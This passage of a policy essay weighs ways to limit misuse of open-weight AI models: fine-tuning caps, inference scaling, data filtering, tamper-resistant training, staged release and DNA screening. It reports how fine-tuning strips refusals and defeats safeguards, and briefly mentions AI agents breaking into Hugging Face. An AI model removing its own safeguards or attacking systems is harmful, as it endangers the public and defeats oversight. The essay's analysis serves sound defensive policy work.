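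Limits on fine-tuning research would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues hope to track the relevant people through interviews, employment records and auditors, and note that the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Research on new frontier models takes a large company's resources, so watching a few thousand people might be enough to control it. But someone looking for a better way to fine-tune a published model can run experiments on one server and may never have worked for an AI company.

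A restriction could still slow this research considerably by stopping open publication and funding, since most researchers obey the law. It would also do serious harm, because the same methods improve models for legitimate users.

### Whether growth in inference weakens caps

Developers can also improve results by letting a model think for longer or make more attempts. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this leaves a gap in laws that regulate a model based on its training, because a developer could keep a training run below the legal threshold and then reach frontier-level ability through heavy inference.

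Ord quantifies the same argument. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. He also notes that developers can easily spread inference, unlike training, over many smaller data centres, so governments would learn less by watching the largest ones.

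Goemans and colleagues give examples of weaker models catching up at inference time. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An open model with only 4 billion weights matched OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new inference technique.

Ruiloba Portilla used public benchmark results to estimate how much extra inference can make up for less training compute. On graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with about 111,000. He estimates that each order of magnitude saved in training requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, although those two token counts differ by only 14 times, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both rates are close to Ord's.

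Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ over how far extra inference can substitute for training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training did better at any given amount of inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore can't match one trained with 10^27 just by using more inference. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but expects developers to keep raising the number of tokens at which they occur. The data partly support him, since newer models generally kept improving over more tokens before their scores levelled off.

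The study didn't cover repeated sampling, in which someone runs a model many times and keeps whatever works. Wei and colleagues got the largest gains in their cyber experiments from methods of this kind, so the study probably understates what extra inference can do for an attacker who can test the results.

A facility cap does little to prevent heavy inference on one problem. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much inference is 100 million tokens. A site with 16 H100s could produce that in under two hours at the speed assumed in the table above. The same site could handle only 13 such problems a day, so the cap is more effective against anyone who needs that much inference for each of thousands of targets.

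Ord similarly argues that if the best results take a lot of inference compute, anyone holding published or stolen weights still needs that compute. A hundredfold increase in inference per task means that the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Open weights would then be less useful to their users and less dangerous to everyone else. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, GovAI's version of the paper, says more cautiously that this would only "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models. That wording seems right, since terrorists or criminals may need to solve only a few problems.

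### Using the delay to prepare defences

Some researchers think governments should put less effort into stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities and more into preparing for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Building the most advanced model takes enormous computing power, so governments can watch for it. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. She argues that chip controls can therefore limit who builds a world-class cluster but can't stop someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement".

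She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enormously costly, but that governments could at least partly enforce them because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI chips are a bottleneck for training frontier models but not for adapting published ones.

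Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, build new AI abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as illustrations because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also supports modest delays in the spread of new capabilities because they lengthen the buffer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend adaptation alongside controls on development. They expect those controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

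The buffer for biology may already have ended. Toner thought it began when OpenAI said its Deep Research model was on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI released that model in early 2025, and the best open models of late 2026 are very probably more capable. The February 2026 trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, so OpenAI may have been too pessimistic. But if OpenAI was right, governments now have to finish any remaining preparations without the buffer.

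Scher and colleagues support better defences but think they are not enough. They think some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour the attacker so strongly that nobody can afford to defend against them. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could have capable models before defenders finish fixing vulnerabilities. Pilz and colleagues agree that biotechnology may greatly favour offence and conclude that governments may need to restrict some capabilities before they spread.

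Toner concedes that her approach could fail. If AI improves very fast, several threats may arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks indefinite control would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. This disagreement depends on how long the delay lasts and how much governments do in that time.

### Caps aimed at superintelligence

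Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that they didn't design their cap to stop terrorists from fine-tuning models. They list misuse among the risks their agreement would reduce, but they wrote it mainly because they fear that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented misuse catastrophe, but not that loss of control. Toner's case against trying to stop the spread of AI is compatible with this view, because it doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier. She is also much less confident that society could adapt to machines smarter than people.

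A cap meant to prevent superintelligence can still serve that aim without preventing small fine-tuning runs. On current evidence, nobody could turn a published model into a superintelligence with a few chips and a few days of training. Building one would probably take a much stronger base model or a huge amount of further training, and a cap obstructs both.

The two dangers are connected, however. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before models can automate AI research, because such models could find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. If a published model reached that level, people could run it on machines too small for inspectors to find and use it to reduce the computation needed for the next one. Restrictions on research would then have to cover research done by models as well as by people. Nobody has measured how far a few hundred agents on one undeclared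 site would get. They might not get far, since AI research also needs chips for experiments, but for a cap aimed at superintelligence this question matters more than whether someone can fine-tune away a model's refusals.

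## Controls on the weights instead of the chips

Anyone with capable weights can fine-tune them on so few chips that a facility cap hardly matters. Other measures change what the weights contain, who can get them, or how easily a person can act on a model's advice. Developers control most of these measures, and must make one of the most important decisions before pretraining begins.

### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

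A person who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever the model has already learned. Developers can limit the damage by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long this ignorance lasts. The team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and Oxford University, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they deleted every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, over 8 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier let some harmless documents back into the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

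The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

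The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). The filtered models still scored low. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

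This attack was small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at recent rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The project that produced their text and test questions cost more than $200,000, and it covered only the fairly harmless material.

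Thorough filtering could also make facility caps more useful. Suppose a developer filters 8 percent of the text out of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set, for a model with 50 billion active parameters. Training the model on the missing 1.2 trillion tokens would take

6 × 50 billion × 1.2 trillion = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is more than three times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and would take 16 H100s about 2.4 years at 30 percent of their peak speed. An attacker would need much less, because a strict filter also removes a lot of harmless biology that the attacker would have no reason to restore. Nobody seems to have measured how much less. The attacker would still need data and computation to restore the rest, unlike someone who only has to remove refusals.

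### How well filtering might work on larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and unable to hold a conversation, and the tests covered facts, not laboratory skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that filtering gets more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models that small have too little dangerous ability to measure. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and this preserved more of the models' knowledge of related biology.

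Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. These figures measure how little the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it later. They tested that separately and found that filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning about ten times as well as a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining. The trend is encouraging, but Mistral Large 4 has almost 600 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

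OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous biological text before pretraining and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect.

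The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset leaves most of its subjects in place, so the model reads about each one less often. The comparison is also rough, since the two models probably differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues see a possible upside, because an attacker who trained gpt-oss on the missing text might not gain much quickly either. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it, and that developers seldom publish enough detail to compare their methods.

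Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in front of it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered models did well too. They point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. This holds for simple facts, but a novice may need help understanding a difficult paper. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested how much a large model's own knowledge matters when it can also search.

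The other weakness is that filtering protects only the model whose developer did it. An attacker can choose a different model, and developers cannot go back and filter the training data of a model they have already trained. If one open developer filters thoroughly and a rival with an equally capable model does not, the public is hardly any safer.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

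O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Knowledge of particular pathogens fits this description. Filtering seems much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn without specialised documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

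Hacking skill overlaps much more with ordinary programming ability. A model that can find a flaw in a program in order to fix it has most of the skill needed to find the same flaw in order to exploit it, and both depend on understanding code. Removing attack tutorials from the training data would leave that understanding in place, and removing the programming material too would ruin the model for its main customers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

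Models also acquire cyber skill after pretraining. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding vulnerabilities, which a pretraining filter would not have prevented. The gpt-oss model failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at managing long tasks, and every developer is trying to improve that for reasons unrelated to hacking. A developer can choose not to train a model specifically to attack systems, but the model still gets better at hacking, more slowly, as its general abilities improve.

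Casper and colleagues report that the effect of filtering training data seems to last when developers remove a whole field, but not when they remove only a niche topic. Even in biology, removing that much has a drawback, because a model that knows nothing about a whole field of virology is less useful to people who develop vaccines.

A newer method might reduce this cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train one model with a removable compartment for each kind of hazardous knowledge. During training, hazardous text changes only the matching compartment. The developer can then switch a compartment off for the public and leave it on for people it trusts. A developer that publishes its weights could presumably delete the compartment first and keep the full version on its own machines. The researchers, from AE Studio and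 Anthropic, found that one such model behaved much like several separately filtered ones, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any products.

### Training weights to resist alteration

Some researchers try to modify a model after pretraining so that later fine-tuning either fails to restore a hazardous ability or damages the model. They may simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to withstand them, or disrupt the way the network processes hazardous text. If this worked well, developers could apply it to models they had already trained, without having to pretrain them again on filtered text.

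Defences meant to make open-weight models resist hostile fine-tuning have not worked well so far. Casper and colleagues say that the inventors of these defences often report that the defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *TamperBench* (2026), a systematic set of tests, found that current defences were largely unsuccessful.

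Inventors' figures for their own defences are less reliable than those of outside teams because a defence is easiest to beat in ways its inventors did not consider. Many defences protect against the particular attacks that researchers used during training, and a real attacker can try others. Casper and colleagues also think there may be a fundamental limit on how thoroughly later training can remove what a model learned in pretraining. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome.

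Combining methods helps a little. O'Brien and colleagues added one of these defences to their filtered models, which made the models worse at using hazardous passages supplied to them. But none of their defences held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They also taught models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone. In some cases it raised the model's scores on the real subject, perhaps because the false documents still taught it the vocabulary.

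### Testing and staged release

Since no safeguard inside the weights is reliable, the decision to publish them matters a great deal. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026 by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, sets out one way to make that decision. The company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Under its policy, it considers whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready, for example whether organisations can patch their systems quickly enough.

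Thinking Machines tested both models itself and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst the models could do, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considered this comparison necessary but not sufficient, and also examined whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

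This process is more careful than what most open developers have described, but Inkling was an easy case. Thinking Machines says that its models are not the most capable at the frontier, so better ones were already available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. The policy will matter more when the company has a model clearly stronger than anything already public and must decide whether to withhold it.

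For such a model, the policy recommends staged release. The company might first offer the model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the company's own machines, and give vetted defenders access before the public. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish later, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, though this is less likely in biology.

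A staged release protects the weights only if they stay with the developer. Meta's original LLaMA was also a staged release, and it leaked about a week after the announcement. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to let people run part of a model themselves without handing over all of it. A developer could keep some of the network's layers on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the model so that people can run it without seeing the weights, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights.

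How well staged release works also depends on competitors. If a company waits six months so that defenders can prepare, they gain little time if a rival publishes an equally capable model after two months.

### Export law and weights

Governments have placed few legal limits on publishing weights. The January 2025 American export rule, since withdrawn, came closest to controlling weights directly. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the model was less powerful than the strongest open one. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

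The reasoning was sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model when a foreign buyer can download a better one for free. But it meant each strong open release could weaken the control, including releases by companies outside the United States. A developer could also escape the rule altogether by publishing its weights. In January 2025 this was mostly a future concern, since training the largest Llama 3 model had taken less than half of 10^26 operations.

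A licence rule can deter a company from selling or sending weights to the wrong customer, but it does nothing to prevent theft. If the rule exempts published weights, it also doesn't stop people from fine-tuning them. China's draft export controls would cover open releases by Chinese companies, but approval would be automatic. To restrain open release, a law would have to let officials refuse it when a model failed a test, and there is no agreement on what that test should be.

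### Hosting sites, cloud providers and DNA suppliers

Once weights are public, the sites that host them can still make dangerous versions harder to find. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. There are many models, built in different ways, and new ones arrive constantly. Testing each one properly would also mean trying to fine-tune it, which would be very expensive across thousands of models.

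According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing such models from the main sites reduces casual use, because most people look there, but determined users can share copies elsewhere, as they did with LLaMA.

Investigators may get more from tools that identify models. Researchers have worked out family trees of related models from the weights alone, and developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights before publishing them. If police found an altered model on a suspect's computer, these methods might show which model it came from. Designers of such marks have not yet found a good balance between making them hard to remove and hard to notice. Identifying a model after an attack would help show which releases had caused harm, but it could not prevent that attack.

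Cloud providers could check the identity of customers who rent chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and to report the training of large models that could help with cyber attacks. A few hours of fine-tuning would not have triggered a report, though the identity check could still discourage some people. The check would matter most for attackers who want to run thousands of agents at once. Someone with one server or a good gaming computer would not need a cloud provider.

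Safeguards outside AI work whichever model an attacker used. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Several of the largest formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework tied federal research money to buying from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Where screening remains voluntary, a buyer may find a supplier that doesn't do it.

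DNA screening is probably a better use of effort than trying to detect small fine-tuning runs. It targets the physical work, which is the hardest part of a biological attack, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers capable of fine-tuning. It would also catch someone who had learned everything from textbooks. Nothing quite like it exists for hacking, where the nearest equivalent is installing security fixes quickly.

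### The case against restricting open weights

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026. The release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, alarmed people in Silicon Valley. The Trump administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter defending open weights, appeared on 24 July. It had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August.

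The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small firms and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own model or paying a frontier developer for every task. They say customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

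Many signatories have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, rent out computers or build products on open models. But Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). EleutherAI, whose researchers led the *Deep Ignorance* study, signed too, so a group can support open weights while working to make them safer.

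Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents gave the signatories a good example. The company switched to an open model because closed ones "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The model was GLM-5.2, according to The Stack. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data in-house.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code, and it would be useful to a criminal for the same reason. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them less restricted versions of their models. That would not help a company that had not signed up before an attack, or one that could not send its logs to an outsider.

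The programmer who blogs as antirez took the argument further, calling open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, when its staff test a new model or misjudge its power. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because it came from a closed developer's own agents. But his argument concerns accidents with the newest models, so it is little reassurance about deliberate misuse of models that anyone can download.

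Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July in a company post. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead that governments keep advanced chips from China, stop the large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

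He disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access favours defenders. For example, he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and said that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

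Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if governments held back open ones, so its motives deserve as much suspicion as those of the signatories. But neither side wants a general ban, so they are closer than the public argument suggested. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence before release.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for most products because the maker can withdraw or repair them. Nobody can do that with published weights, which is a strong argument for testing the most capable models before release. But tests can miss dangers, and even OpenAI could not be sure it had found the most dangerous capabilities gpt-oss could gain through fine-tuning. A strict rule might block useful models on weak evidence, while a lenient one might approve a dangerous model. Amodei's post doesn't specify what should happen to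 an open model that fails its tests. If the developer could still publish it, testing would warn defenders but would not restrict access to the weights.
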